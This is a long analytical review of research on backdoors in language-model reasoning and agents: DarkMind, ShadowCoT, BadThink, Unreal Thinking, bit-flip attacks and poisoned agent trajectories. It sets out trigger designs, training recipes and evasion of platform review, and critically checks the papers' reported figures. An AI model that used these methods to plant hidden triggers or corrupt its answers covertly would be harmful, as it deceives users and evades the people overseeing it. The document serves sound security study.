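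Guo and colleagues state that DarkMind can get past platform-level safety measures and that they were the first to expose this weakness in a live production system. Their evidence is that commercial models accepted and followed the instructions, and that GenVerifyCode worked as a custom GPT. For ethical reasons they never published an assistant, so no store reviewed one. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a GPT may go through an automatic check before its builder shares it more broadly or publishes it, so a GPT kept private may never be checked. The experiments therefore show that the models themselves did not refuse the rule, which is unsurprising because a request to add 1 to a number contains nothing that safety training would teach a model to reject. It is unknown whether a store would have caught it. Zhang and colleagues didn't publish their backdoored assistants either.

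### Is this only a malicious system prompt?

A sceptic could say that "backdoor" is too strong a word here, because the model is working as intended when it follows its developer's instructions, even though these instructions are dishonest. When an attacker tampers with a model's weights, nobody can find the resulting rule by reading the weights. Here the rule is a sentence stored on the platform's servers, and an employee who noticed it could remove the assistant in minutes. Moving the condition from the query into the reasoning doesn't hide it from that employee, because the instructions state the condition either way.

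The people harmed by a hidden rule in an assistant's instructions can't read it. OpenAI allows a builder to let others view a GPT's settings in some cases, but not when the GPT is in the public store or open to anyone with the link. Users have to judge the assistant by its behaviour, which a conditional rule leaves normal most of the time. To them, an assistant with a hidden rule looks much the same as a model with altered weights.

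Users can sometimes discover the hidden rule by reading a summary of the model's thinking. The DarkMind paper reproduces a summary of o1's thinking about whether flying fish have good eyesight, in which the model writes that it will "reverse the result, justify the reasoning" if the trigger word appears. This is a strange weakness in an attack designed for stealth, although few users read such summaries and older models without a separate thinking stage do not produce them.

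DarkMind does not reveal a new flaw inside the model, and the platform can fix the problem without retraining anything. The danger therefore depends almost entirely on whether someone with access checks the instructions for hidden rules. This is hard because legitimate assistants also have many conditional rules, such as "if the customer asks for a refund, give this address." When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for suspicious conditions sentence by sentence, it found every rule they had planted but also flagged some clean instructions.

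Zhang and colleagues go further and call manual review of over 3 million GPTs infeasible, because adults read between 170 and 280 words a minute. But at 357 words per assistant, the middle length in their tests, reading all the instructions once would take roughly 64,000 to 105,000 hours, or about 30 to 50 working years. That is expensive but possible for a company of OpenAI's size. However, searching carefully for a subtle rule takes longer than silent reading, and builders can change their instructions after the review.

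### How platforms review instructions in 2026

In its launch announcement, *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI promised a review process with both human and automated parts. Its current help page on sharing mentions only that a GPT may go through an automatic check against sharing and policy requirements. A builder whose GPT fails can edit it, appeal where that option exists, or keep using it privately. Builders change a live GPT by selecting "Update", and the page mentions no further check at that point.

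OpenAI is phasing out this system. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create them on October 26, 2026. Some workspaces with an approved deferral can keep their existing GPTs until February 28, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*.

The rules for plugins, the replacement, come closer to addressing the problem. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptive text that conceals behaviour or overrides the platform's safeguards, even if the text is encoded. OpenAI automatically scans a plugin's skills, which hold its instructions, for compliance with its security, privacy and usage policies, and it verifies the developer's identity. An addition rule would clearly break the requirement that plugins behave predictably and give accurate results. However, OpenAI does not describe how the scan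 would recognise such a rule, and nothing in the rule looks like a security or privacy violation.

According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer can submit a plugin only after the skill scan finishes successfully, and a review team then decides whether to approve it. If the plugin connects to outside tools, the developer must also supply five test cases in which it should act, three in which it should not, and a video. Plugins made only of skills, the closest equivalent of a DarkMind assistant, do not need any of these. The test cases would probably not expose a latent trigger anyway, because the developer writes them and could choose harmless ones, as Guo and colleagues did with their conversation starters. One improvement over custom GPTs is that any change to a skill requires a new upload, which is checked and reviewed again.

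Other marketplaces have required far less of publishers. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to the security company Snyk, publishing there took one text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. Coding assistants also read rule files that developers keep in a project's folder and copy between projects. These files don't go through a store, so they are checked only by whoever reviews changes to the project.

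### Documented cases

Attackers have already used skills to deliver hidden instructions. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a ClawHub skill that posed as the official tool for managing skills and gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The original disappeared from the marketplace on February 3, 2026, but a variant with nearly 100 installations was still available.

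Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found two more malicious ClawHub skills, which posed as assistants for stock traders. Both contained the same false "prerequisite", which sent the agent to a website with commands to paste into a terminal. The marketplace had some form of check by then, but its listings labelled one skill "Pass" and the other "Review" even though both contained the same malicious passage.

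*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a sweep of thousands of skills and a manual review of hundreds. The researchers used the results to define eight categories of threat and build a scanner that combines fixed rules with language models acting as judges. They rate one category as critical: hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. A rule that makes a mathematics skill add incorrectly would be hard to place in this category, because arithmetic is part of that skill's purpose. The categories are also based on behaviour seen in real skills, so the scanner may not be designed for an attack that nobody has yet found in use.

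The two campaigns tried to make an agent or its user run malicious commands. No published incident appears to involve a rule that corrupts the answer when something specific appears in the model's reasoning. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a total that is off by three dollars looks like an ordinary language model mistake. Victims of a stolen password or a hijacked computer are more likely to look for the cause.

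## Hijacking attention heads and internal activations

An attacker who controls the model itself, and not just an assistant's instructions, can put harmful behaviour in its parameters and intermediate calculations, where there is no written rule for a reviewer to find. *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on four open models. In the published design, the payload works inside the model, but the trigger is a phrase in the user's query. This doesn't support the paper's description of the backdoor as conditioning on the model's internal reasoning states, which would make it a clear case of a trigger inside the model.

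The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. Several conflict with one another, and the journal version may have corrected them.

### Heads, the residual stream and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Mistral 7B. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. This running total is called the residual stream.

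Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. When a model has written "36 plus 5 is", some heads give most of their weight to the tokens for 36 and 5 and copy information about them into the current token's activations. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

After the last layer, the model converts the current token's list of numbers into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. ShadowCoT interferes with the heads, the residual stream and the logits.

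### How ShadowCoT alters the calculation

#### Selecting the heads

The attacker first looks for heads that matter for one kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues list the symbols that carry the meaning in that kind of problem, such as mathematical operators or logical connectives, and use a grammatical parse to find the words directly linked to each symbol. They then measure how much of a head's attention runs along those links:

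$$\xi^{(l,h)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum A^{(l,h)} \odot F\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\left[\sum A^{(l,h)}\right]}$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}$ is the table of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$. $F$ is a table of ones and zeros that keeps only the links of interest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The attack targets heads whose score exceeds a threshold, except those that also score highly on general text. If the backdoor covers several kinds of problem, the attack assigns each kind its own heads where possible, so that the alterations don't interfere with one another.

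The formula can't be exactly what the researchers computed. Because each token's attention weights add up to 1, the sum in the denominator is the length of the text, which is the same for every head. The numerator can't exceed the length of the task text. A head could therefore pass the threshold of 1.8 only if the task texts were on average more than 1.8 times as long as the general ones, and text length doesn't depend on the head.

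#### Training the replacement parameters

The attack keeps the selected heads' original parameters and trains a second set that the model uses only when the trigger is present. Training has three stages.

In the first, the replacement parameters learn from questions that contain the trigger phrase, each paired with a fluent but mistaken solution and the resulting wrong answer. In one example, Sarah has 12 apples, gives away 4 and buys 3, but the solution adds 4 instead of 3 and ends with 12. Zhao and colleagues built more than 12,000 of these solutions. Language models wrote over 9,000, and people verified more than 3,000.

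The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The model now writes its own corrupted solutions, and a separate reward model scores them for fluency and stealth. As described, the reward doesn't require a wrong answer, and an honest solution can be fluent too. So the pressure towards wrong answers must come from the first stage and from the people who later discard unsuitable solutions. The third stage repeats the first stage's training on the remaining solutions.

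#### Shifting the activations and the output

Two further components keep the model reasoning incorrectly as it writes. One adds a small vector to the residual stream at selected layers. The attacker computes the vector's direction in advance to make wrong answers more likely. The vector is up to twice as strong in the deepest layers as in the shallowest, and a cap on its size keeps the activations within their normal range.

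The other component turns the shifted residual stream into a bias $v_t$ and adds it to the logits:

$$\text{logits}'_t = \text{logits}_t + \gamma \, t \, v_t$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens written so far and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bias. The bias on the 200th token is 20 times as strong as on the 10th, so early steps can look sound while later ones drift. This scaling would probably work badly on current reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. The bias would overwhelm the model's own logits unless $\gamma$ were so small that it hardly affected short answers. Zhao and colleagues do not report how success varies with output length.

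This component is also hard to reconstruct from the paper. By the published definition, $v_t$ has as many entries as the residual stream, 4,096 for Mistral 7B, while the logits have one entry for each of about 32,000 vocabulary tokens, so the two can't be added. The matrix that produces $v_t$ would have about 17 million parameters, but the paper lists only 1.2 million for the whole component. The researchers presumably used a compressed version that they don't describe. For ethical reasons they released neither their trigger templates nor the trained models, so outsiders can't easily check.

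### What the experiments measured

The four models were Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Zhao and colleagues used GSM8K, StrategyQA, the algebra problems in AQUA-RAT, and ProofNet. They describe ProofNet as logic puzzles, but its full title refers to formalizing and proving undergraduate mathematics. Their example from it is a short puzzle about whether the ground is wet, so it's unclear what the ProofNet scores measure.

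The experiments used 400 questions from each benchmark, plus a copy of each question with a trigger phrase added. This design is better than that of the DarkMind experiments in one respect, because it measures the model's accuracy with and without the trigger on the same questions.

The ASR counts every triggered question that ends in a wrong answer. The step-hijacking rate is the share of triggered cases in which a reasoning step differs from the correct one. The table gives the ASR for ShadowCoT and three earlier attacks that the researchers rebuilt for comparison. One of them, SABER, targets models that write code.

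| Attack | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AQUA-RAT | Falcon, ProofNet | Llama 2, StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | 81.2% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 73.4% | 80.1% |
| SABER | 84.3% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 80.3% |
| DarkMind (rebuilt) | 86.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% | 84.9% |
| ShadowCoT | 91.1% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

ShadowCoT's average step-hijacking rate on the same four pairs was 84.9%, compared with 75.7% for the rebuilt DarkMind. These are only four of the sixteen possible combinations of model and benchmark. Across all four benchmarks, ShadowCoT's average attack success rate was 88.4% on Mistral and 89.1% on Falcon. The 94.4% success rate in the paper's abstract is its best result, from Mistral on AQUA-RAT. It appears beside a step-hijacking rate of 88.4%, but that figure comes from a different experiment, and the step-hijacking rate for Mistral on AQUA-RAT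 was 89.7%.

The figures for Mistral on GSM8K conflict more seriously. The comparison above gives 91.1%, the paper's main results give 77.4%, and a third experiment, which trained the backdoor on one benchmark at a time, gives 89.2%. The training conditions may explain some of the spread, but the paper offers no explanation. Using 77.4% in the comparison would lower ShadowCoT's average to 87.7%, shrink its lead over the rebuilt DarkMind from 6.3 points to 2.8, and place it last of the four attacks on GSM8K.

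#### Clean accuracy

Zhao and colleagues report that Mistral's average accuracy without a trigger fell from 89.1% to 88.8%. When the trigger is absent, the model runs on its original parameters without the push and the bias, so it should behave like the untouched model. Unless the 0.3-point drop is noise, it must come from clean questions that set off the backdoor by accident. Activating on about 6 of the 1,600 clean questions would be enough to cause it. Ordinary users might set off the backdoor more often, since the triggers are natural-sounding invitations to reason carefully, which people do put in their prompts.

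Zhao and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 92.1% on GSM8K for Mistral 7B, slightly above the 91.2% that Xiang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with ordinary chain of thought. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 would not normally come close to that. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all of their models, which may have raised the score if the training problems were similar, but they don't explain it. If Mistral's real accuracy was lower, more of the ASR comes from ordinary mistakes rather than the backdoor.

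#### Which components matter

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time on Mistral to see what each contributes. They also tried two ordinary ways of training a backdoor. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes every parameter.

| Version | ASR | Step-hijacking rate | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ShadowCoT | 91.3% | 88.4% | 10 million |
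| Whole attention layers instead of selected heads | 85.2% | 80.6% | 65 million |
| No push on the residual stream | 83.5% | 78.9% | 8.5 million |
| No bias on the logits | 86.7% | 80.3% | 8.8 million |
| Neither push nor bias | 78.4% | 73.2% | 7.3 million |
| LoRA | 87.6% | 82.1% | 80 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.1% | 90.2% | 7,000 million |

Most of the effect comes from the replacement heads, which produced wrong answers 78.4% of the time without the push or the bias. Full fine-tuning was slightly more effective than the complete attack. ShadowCoT's advantage is that it is small, at about 0.15% of the model's parameters.

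Training selected heads did better than training whole attention layers and used less than a sixth of the parameters, which suggests that selecting heads helps. The paper doesn't show that the selection score picks the right heads, because it has no test that trains the same number of heads chosen at random.

A backdoor trained for one benchmark had some effect on the others, with attack success rates between 21% and 33%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overlap between kinds of reasoning. They also report that Mistral got 8% to 14% of the questions wrong with no attack, so part of that effect is ordinary error.

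#### Hijacking by step

On Mistral, the step-hijacking rate was 75.6% at the first step, 82.7% at the second and 91.2% at the fifth. The rate rose in the same way on the other three models, from lower starting points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that late reasoning is more vulnerable, and suggest that a late error leaves the model less room to correct itself.

The snowball effect described earlier is a simpler explanation for part of the rise, because a wrong first step also spoils the later steps that build on it. Only 75.6% of the chains were wrong at the start, so some of the increase must come from new errors, but the figures don't show how much easier later steps are to corrupt in themselves.

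They also conflict with another result in the paper. For Mistral, the researchers recorded the step at which each chain first went wrong and report a peak around step 4. If 75.6% of the chains were already wrong at step 1, at most 24.4% can have first gone wrong later. The two experiments must have counted errors differently.

The step-hijacking rate may also include harmless variation. For example, a model could correctly price each of the baker's batches separately while the reference solution adds the loaves first. The paper doesn't report this rate for an unmodified model, which would show how often such variation occurs.

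Zhao and colleagues' results give little support to the claim, which they repeat, that more capable reasoners follow corrupted reasoning more faithfully. The distilled DeepSeek model, the only one of the four that learned from a reasoning model, had the lowest step-hijacking rate at every step. It was also by far the smallest, so either its training or its size could explain the lower rate.

#### Wrong answers without a wrong step

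Sometimes the triggered model wrote only correct steps but still gave a wrong answer, which Zhao and colleagues call shortcutting. Llama 2 and the distilled DeepSeek model did it most, especially on GSM8K, and Mistral did it least. The researchers suggest that these models learned to connect the trigger directly with a wrong answer and bypassed the corrupted reasoning. They consider this a partial failure because they wanted the reasoning to lead to the error. The poisoning experiments described earlier had the reverse result, in which the reasoning was wrong but the answer was often unaffected.

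Other attacks aim for shortcutting. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reason correctly but answer incorrectly. Its attack success rate was generally above 90% across four datasets and five models, with 5% of the training data poisoned. A reader who checks each step and then trusts the conclusion would miss both kinds of attack. Comparing the last step with the answer would catch them, and is much easier than finding a false step in an internally consistent chain.

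### What the DarkMind baseline was

DarkMind's rule is written in an assistant's instructions, so the attack does not manipulate token representations or encode latent triggers into embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens when they enter the model. Zhao and colleagues say it does both, but elsewhere in the same paper they more accurately describe its triggers as hidden conditions that activate within the reasoning.

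The researchers rebuilt the earlier attacks with the same settings, including the trigger format and the proportion of poisoned training data. DarkMind doesn't poison training data, and if the rebuilt version was triggered by a phrase in the query, as ShadowCoT is, it lacked the latent trigger that distinguishes DarkMind.

Its results also look different from the original's. The rebuilt DarkMind reached 79.6% on StrategyQA with Llama 2 7B, while Guo and colleagues reached only 47.4% with the newer Llama 3. Their payload reversed the correct answer, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large and in an unexpected direction.

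The 6.3-point lead is therefore evidence that ShadowCoT beats some trained backdoor with a query trigger, but it is little evidence about how ShadowCoT compares with DarkMind. The same doubt applies to the paper's other comparisons with DarkMind, including the claims that ShadowCoT's corrupted reasoning reads more fluently and that detectors flag it less often. A fair test would also have to account for what each attacker controls. A DarkMind attacker needs only a text box for instructions, while a ShadowCoT attacker needs access to the model's parameters and, as its gate suggests, to the program that runs them.

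### Where ShadowCoT's trigger sits

The part of the design that decides whether to attack is a gate. For each kind of problem, with trigger phrase $\tau$, the paper defines it as

$$g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(E(q), E(\tau)) \ge 0.85 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$E$ is a sentence encoder, a separate small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The function sim measures how similar two lists are. If the query is similar enough to the trigger phrase, $g$ is 1 and the model uses the replacement heads.

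This condition does not include the reasoning steps $r_1$ to $r_n$ or any activation of the attacked model. The published algorithm evaluates the gate once, before the model writes its first token, so nothing in the reasoning can activate or deactivate the backdoor. By the definitions used for the other attacks, ShadowCoT has a query trigger.

ShadowCoT's claim about internal reasoning states is true of its payload. The bias on the logits depends on the residual stream at each token, so what the backdoor does at a given step depends on what the model is computing there. The trigger is in the user's text, though someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the model's own reasoning sets off the attack. This matters a lot to defenders because a filter on the user's text has access to ShadowCoT's trigger but not to DarkMind's.

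The gate probably didn't work exactly as the paper describes. The paper defines a triggered query as the question plus the trigger phrase, but its formula for the gate compares the phrase only with the question. Even if the encoder read the full query, a word problem about pencils followed by a short remark about careful reasoning probably wouldn't score 0.85 against the remark alone, because most of the text is about pencils. The researchers may have compared the phrase with individual sentences instead. The paper's algorithm also differs from the formula by applying a threshold of 0.9 directly to the similarity, which would leave the 0.85 unused.

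### Extra code or altered weights

An ordinary open model is a file of parameters, or weights, that standard software runs. ShadowCoT as published needs operations that this software doesn't perform. It uses a second model to compare the user's query with a hidden phrase, swaps one set of attention heads for another between queries, pushes the residual stream in a chosen direction and adds a bias that grows with each token. The attacker therefore has to control the program that runs the model as well as its weights.

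If an attacker uploaded only a weights file and a victim ran it with standard software, the published gate would be missing. The attacker could install the replacement heads permanently, but they are trained only on triggered questions, so accuracy on questions without the trigger might collapse. Zhao and colleagues don't report a test without the gate. The LoRA and full fine-tuning versions might work from the weights alone, but the paper doesn't specify whether those versions kept the gate.

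The attack is therefore most plausible where the attacker runs the model as a service, or persuades someone to install custom software with it. A dishonest operator already has simpler options, such as a hidden instruction like DarkMind's. ShadowCoT would produce wrong reasoning without an instruction in the prompt that the model could reveal.

#### Triggers that the weights themselves detect

Other work shows that a model can recognise a trigger without outside code. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model trained to change language when it meets a certain sequence of tokens. Attention heads spread over the first 10% to 20% of the layers read these tokens in order and build a representation of the trigger at the last position in the text. This signal then travels through the middle layers and redirects the output in the late layers.

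Some backdoors make a model switch languages, a harmless payload that researchers choose because it is easy to measure. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies these backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, to find which features detect the trigger, which pass the signal on and which produce the output. The backdoor used language mechanisms that the model already had. This makes it harder to remove, because there may be no separate malicious part to cut out.

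In both cases the trigger is in the input. But a transformer processes the tokens it generates the same way it processes its input, so attention heads that can detect a phrase in a query could in principle detect one in a reasoning step. A latent trigger in the weights would not need a gate like ShadowCoT's.

#### Twelve flipped bits

In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a model's behaviour with a far smaller change than ShadowCoT's 10 million parameters. Computers store parameters in memory as bits, and the Rowhammer attack can flip some of these bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. The attacker needs a copy of the open model to work out which bits to flip, but doesn't need to train or distribute it. Yan and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence that such flips are feasible on real phones and servers.

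The researchers searched for bit flips that would make a model praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi, or cast doubt on climate science. In Llama 3.2 3B, flipping 12 bits, three quarters of them in the attention parts of the network, was enough to shift sentiment about the two drinks. The shift passed the researchers' threshold on 84.6% of prompts, against 12.8% for the unaltered model. Across three models and both topics, the rate ranged from 59.0% to 84.6%. Sentiment toward 14 other brands moved by 0.021 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the model's general language ability hardly changed.

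Yan and colleagues state that their attack uses no trigger, because the attacker never has to insert anything into the input and the bias appears whenever the target topic comes up. In the broader sense of a condition that sets off hidden behaviour, the topic is a trigger, much like the rule about world news that Zhang and colleagues tested. In the published examples, the user's question names the drinks or climate change, so the query itself meets the condition. The bias might also appear if a user asked what to serve at a party and Coca-Cola came up only in the model's reasoning, which would make the trigger latent, but the experiments do not cover that case. Yan and colleagues list ShadowCoT among the attacks that need a trigger.

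### What a trigger read from hidden states would require

A hidden state is the content of the residual stream at some layer and token. A backdoor could be triggered when the hidden states that arise as the model reasons meet some condition. For example, it might activate whenever they indicate that the model is unsure of an intermediate result, without requiring any particular word in the query or the reasoning.

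Such a trigger would still depend on the text. With fixed weights and no random noise in the calculation, the hidden state at step $i$ is a function of what the model has read and written so far:

$$h_i = F(q \oplus r_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus r_i)$$

The hidden state $h_i$ is computed from the query and the reasoning steps, so any condition on it is also a condition on them. The new difficulty would be that nobody might be able to state the condition in words. A reviewer can look for a rule about addition, but a threshold on a combination of 4,096 numbers has no wording to look for. The condition would count as a latent trigger only if the steps affected whether it was met. If the hidden state only recorded the subject of the query, the condition would amount to a topic trigger.

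To build a backdoor triggered by internal activations, an attacker would have to sort training examples by the model's activations instead of by their text, and train the model to misbehave on only one group. Training would also change those activations, so the trigger condition would shift as the model learned. Experiments would be needed to show whether this is a serious obstacle. The studies of language switching at least show that ordinary attention heads can detect a condition and pass on a signal without extra code.

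To prove that a backdoor's trigger depends on a model's activations, an experiment would have to keep the text the same, change only the activations, and show that the backdoor switches on. ShadowCoT's gate would fail this test because it processes the query with a separate encoder and never receives the attacked model's activations.

No attack with a trigger of this kind appears to have been published by October 2026. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (October 2026) groups related attacks under five headings: explicit triggers, ordinary meanings used as triggers, combinations of several triggers, build-up over time, and manipulation of the reasoning path. None of the headings mentions hidden states. This is weak evidence, since the list covers only the work closest to that paper's own attack.

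The nearest case is probably *MetaBackdoor* (2026), in which the trigger is the length of the input, regardless of its wording. In a test much like the one described above, the researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the length that sets off the backdoor, and changed only the position numbers that the model attaches to its tokens. Shifting all the positions by the same amount should make little difference, because attention in these models depends mainly on the distance between tokens. But spacing the positions further apart made the backdoor activate much more often.

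This shows that the backdoor responds to distances between tokens as represented in the attention heads. In normal use, though, those distances grow only when the text gets longer, and a program can count the tokens in a query. The model's own output also lengthens the text, which could make defense harder. If the trained condition responds to total length, a short query that leads to a long chain of thought could set off the backdoor partway through the reasoning. The position tests varied the input but not the length of the answer, so they don't show whether this happens.

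## Triggers trained into the model and triggers met during agent tasks

A DarkMind rule has to stay in the assistant's instructions while the attack runs, and ShadowCoT as published needs its own software. A backdoor learned through ordinary training needs neither, and nothing in the training method confines its trigger to the query. When developers train a model on worked solutions, they adjust its parameters to reduce a loss, which for one example is

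$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid q,\; y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the solution, including both the reasoning and the answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the solution before it. The model learns to predict each token from the query $q$ and $y_{<t}$. An attacker can add training examples in which the solution goes wrong after a certain pattern in either $q$ or $y_{<t}$. When the model is in use, it writes $y_{<t}$ itself, so a pattern there would be a latent trigger. Most trained attacks on reasoning put the pattern in $q$.

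### BadThink

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a backdoor into a model that makes it reason at enormous length. The backdoor is meant to raise costs for whoever operates the model, since they pay for every token it writes, without changing the answer. The attacker controls only part of the data that someone else uses for fine-tuning, for example by contributing to a public dataset. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026.

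Each poisoned example adds a trigger phrase to the question, puts a long preamble with no logical steps before the original reasoning, and keeps the correct answer. Another language model wrote many candidates and scored them for fluency and fit, and the researchers kept the best. The trigger is a polite request for careful work, worded in stilted vocabulary. Ordinary users would rarely type it, so the attacker would probably have to send it.

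The table shows the results with a preamble of at least 40,000 words. For each benchmark, it gives the length of the triggered reasoning relative to the clean reasoning and the change in accuracy when the trigger is present.

| Model | MATH-500: length | MATH-500: accuracy | GSM8K: length | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ×17.6 | −37% | ×62.6 | −82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | ×14.9 | −8% | ×63.9 | −5% |
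| OpenR1 7B | ×10.7 | −9% | ×51.3 | −27% |
| Light-R1 7B | ×16.4 | −23% | ×57.4 | −86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | ×17.1 | 0% | ×54.8 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | ×12.1 | −8% | ×59.6 | 0% |

The abstract's "over 17×" on MATH-500 is the highest figure in this range, and the average across the six models is about 15×. The abstract also describes the final outputs as consistent, which is true of the 14B model and roughly true of the 32B. Two of the smaller models lost more than 80% on GSM8K, although Liu and colleagues write that such deviations were never critical failures. Some of these models may have reached the output limit before giving an answer. An operator would notice a drop that large much sooner than a higher bill.

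Liu and colleagues attribute the larger multiples on GSM8K to its short, loosely structured questions, which they think invite open-ended reasoning. Much of the difference probably arises because GSM8K solutions are short, so a preamble of fixed length increases their length by a larger factor than it would for longer solutions.

The attack success rate was 100% in every row of the table, but an attack counted as a success whenever the reasoning ran to more than twice its usual length. The rate stayed at 100% as the researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 10% to 40%. They call 10% minimal, but it is still a lot for an attacker who can only contribute to a public dataset.

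### Hijacking the reasoning in two stages

In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a backdoor that an attacker could distribute as an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that users attach to an open model. In their scenario, the attacker advertises the adapter as an upgrade, perhaps for reasoning in a specialist field. The base model's weights contain no backdoor, and its maker has done nothing wrong.

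The trigger is a fixed piece of text at the end of the query. When it is present, the model complies with harmful requests and writes reasoning to match. Chang and colleagues found it hard to teach both at once, because the reasoning and the answer form one continuous text and errors in the first part destabilise the second. They therefore split the training:

- In the first stage the model learned from 500 triggered examples that paired harmless or refusing reasoning with a harmful answer, mixed with about 6,000 ordinary examples.
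- In the second stage it learned from 80 examples whose reasoning supported the harmful answer. Models with safety training tend to refuse to write such reasoning, so the researchers worked backwards from existing answers to reasoning that resembled them.

The first stage relies on the loose connection between a model's reasoning and its answer, which hindered the poisoning experiments described earlier. Chang and colleagues wanted to corrupt the answer first and could ignore the reasoning until later.

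The tests covered three small models, none of them built for long reasoning. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate with the trigger was 99% for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and 100% for Llama 3.2 3B. Without the trigger it was 0%, 2% and 0%. A baseline labelled LRFT, presumably ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, also reached 99% with the trigger on all three models, but without it the models still complied 54%, 14% and 53% of the time. The two stages therefore mainly made the backdoor stealthier and barely changed its success rate with the trigger.

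Chang and colleagues report that the attack preserved mathematical ability and seemed to improve it, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 39% to 81% for DeepSeek and from 79% to 93% for Llama. They credit the ordinary math examples in the training mix. But the higher figures are labeled Pass@5, which usually means a question counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, DeepSeek scored 51% and Llama scored 76%, slightly below its original 79%.

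The researchers also tried a repair that does not require knowing the trigger: they fine-tuned the backdoored models on examples whose reasoning includes explicit safety checks. The triggered ASR on AdvBench fell to 1% for Qwen and 0% for Llama, but outright refusals of harmless requests rose from 16% to 30% for Qwen and from 14% to 22% for Llama. This repair works because the payload is recognisably harmful, so a safety check would not catch a backdoor that adds 1 to a number.

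### Agents and what they read along the way

Yang and colleagues write one step of an agent's work as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\; ta_{<i},\; o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

where $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that comes back, such as a page of search results, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. $O$ is the environment. Each new thought depends on the query, on earlier thoughts and actions, and on earlier observations, and a trained backdoor could in principle watch any of these.

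Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on poisoned records of agents performing tasks. Both shopping backdoors described earlier promote Adidas. A request for sneakers triggers the Query-Attack, and the brand's appearance in the search results triggers the Observation-Attack. The table gives the share of test runs that showed the planted behaviour, by number of poisoned training examples.

| Poisoned examples | Query-Attack | Observation-Attack |
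|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Fifty examples made up 2.6% of the training data, far less than BadThink's lowest setting. The Observation-Attack was tested on requests where a normal search returns Adidas sneakers, so the 78% rate applies when the trigger is available. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder for a model to respond to a trigger in an observation than to one in the query. But the Observation-Attack generally did less damage to the agent's other work, which they suggest is because it leaves the agent's first thought unchanged.

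With 50 poisoned examples, the observation-triggered agent completed 89% of the sneaker purchases, compared with 86% for a clean agent. Its average reward, the benchmark's score for how well a purchase fits the request, dropped from 64.5 to 40.0, which a shop tracking only completed orders would miss.

The third form, the Thought-Attack, is the backdoor that steers the agent to one translation tool. Despite its name, it is triggered by the user's query, which asks for a translation, rather than by the agent's thoughts. Yang and colleagues report its success rates only in a graph, which shows the agent calling the chosen tool more often as more of the training records call it.

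#### Between the query and the reasoning

In the Observation-Attack, the trigger comes from a website, not from the user's query or the model's output. The model's choices still affect whether the trigger appears, because the observation $o_i$ depends on what the agent did. For example, searches for "running shoes" and "cheap white trainers" may return different brands. The same request can therefore activate the backdoor on one run but not on another, as with DarkMind.

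The two cases may differ little inside the network, since search results and reasoning steps both reach the model as earlier tokens in one text. They differ in who can control and inspect the trigger. An attacker can put a trigger word on a web page, which gives them a way to choose when the backdoor activates. A program can also read an observation before the model does, whereas the model writes its reasoning steps itself.

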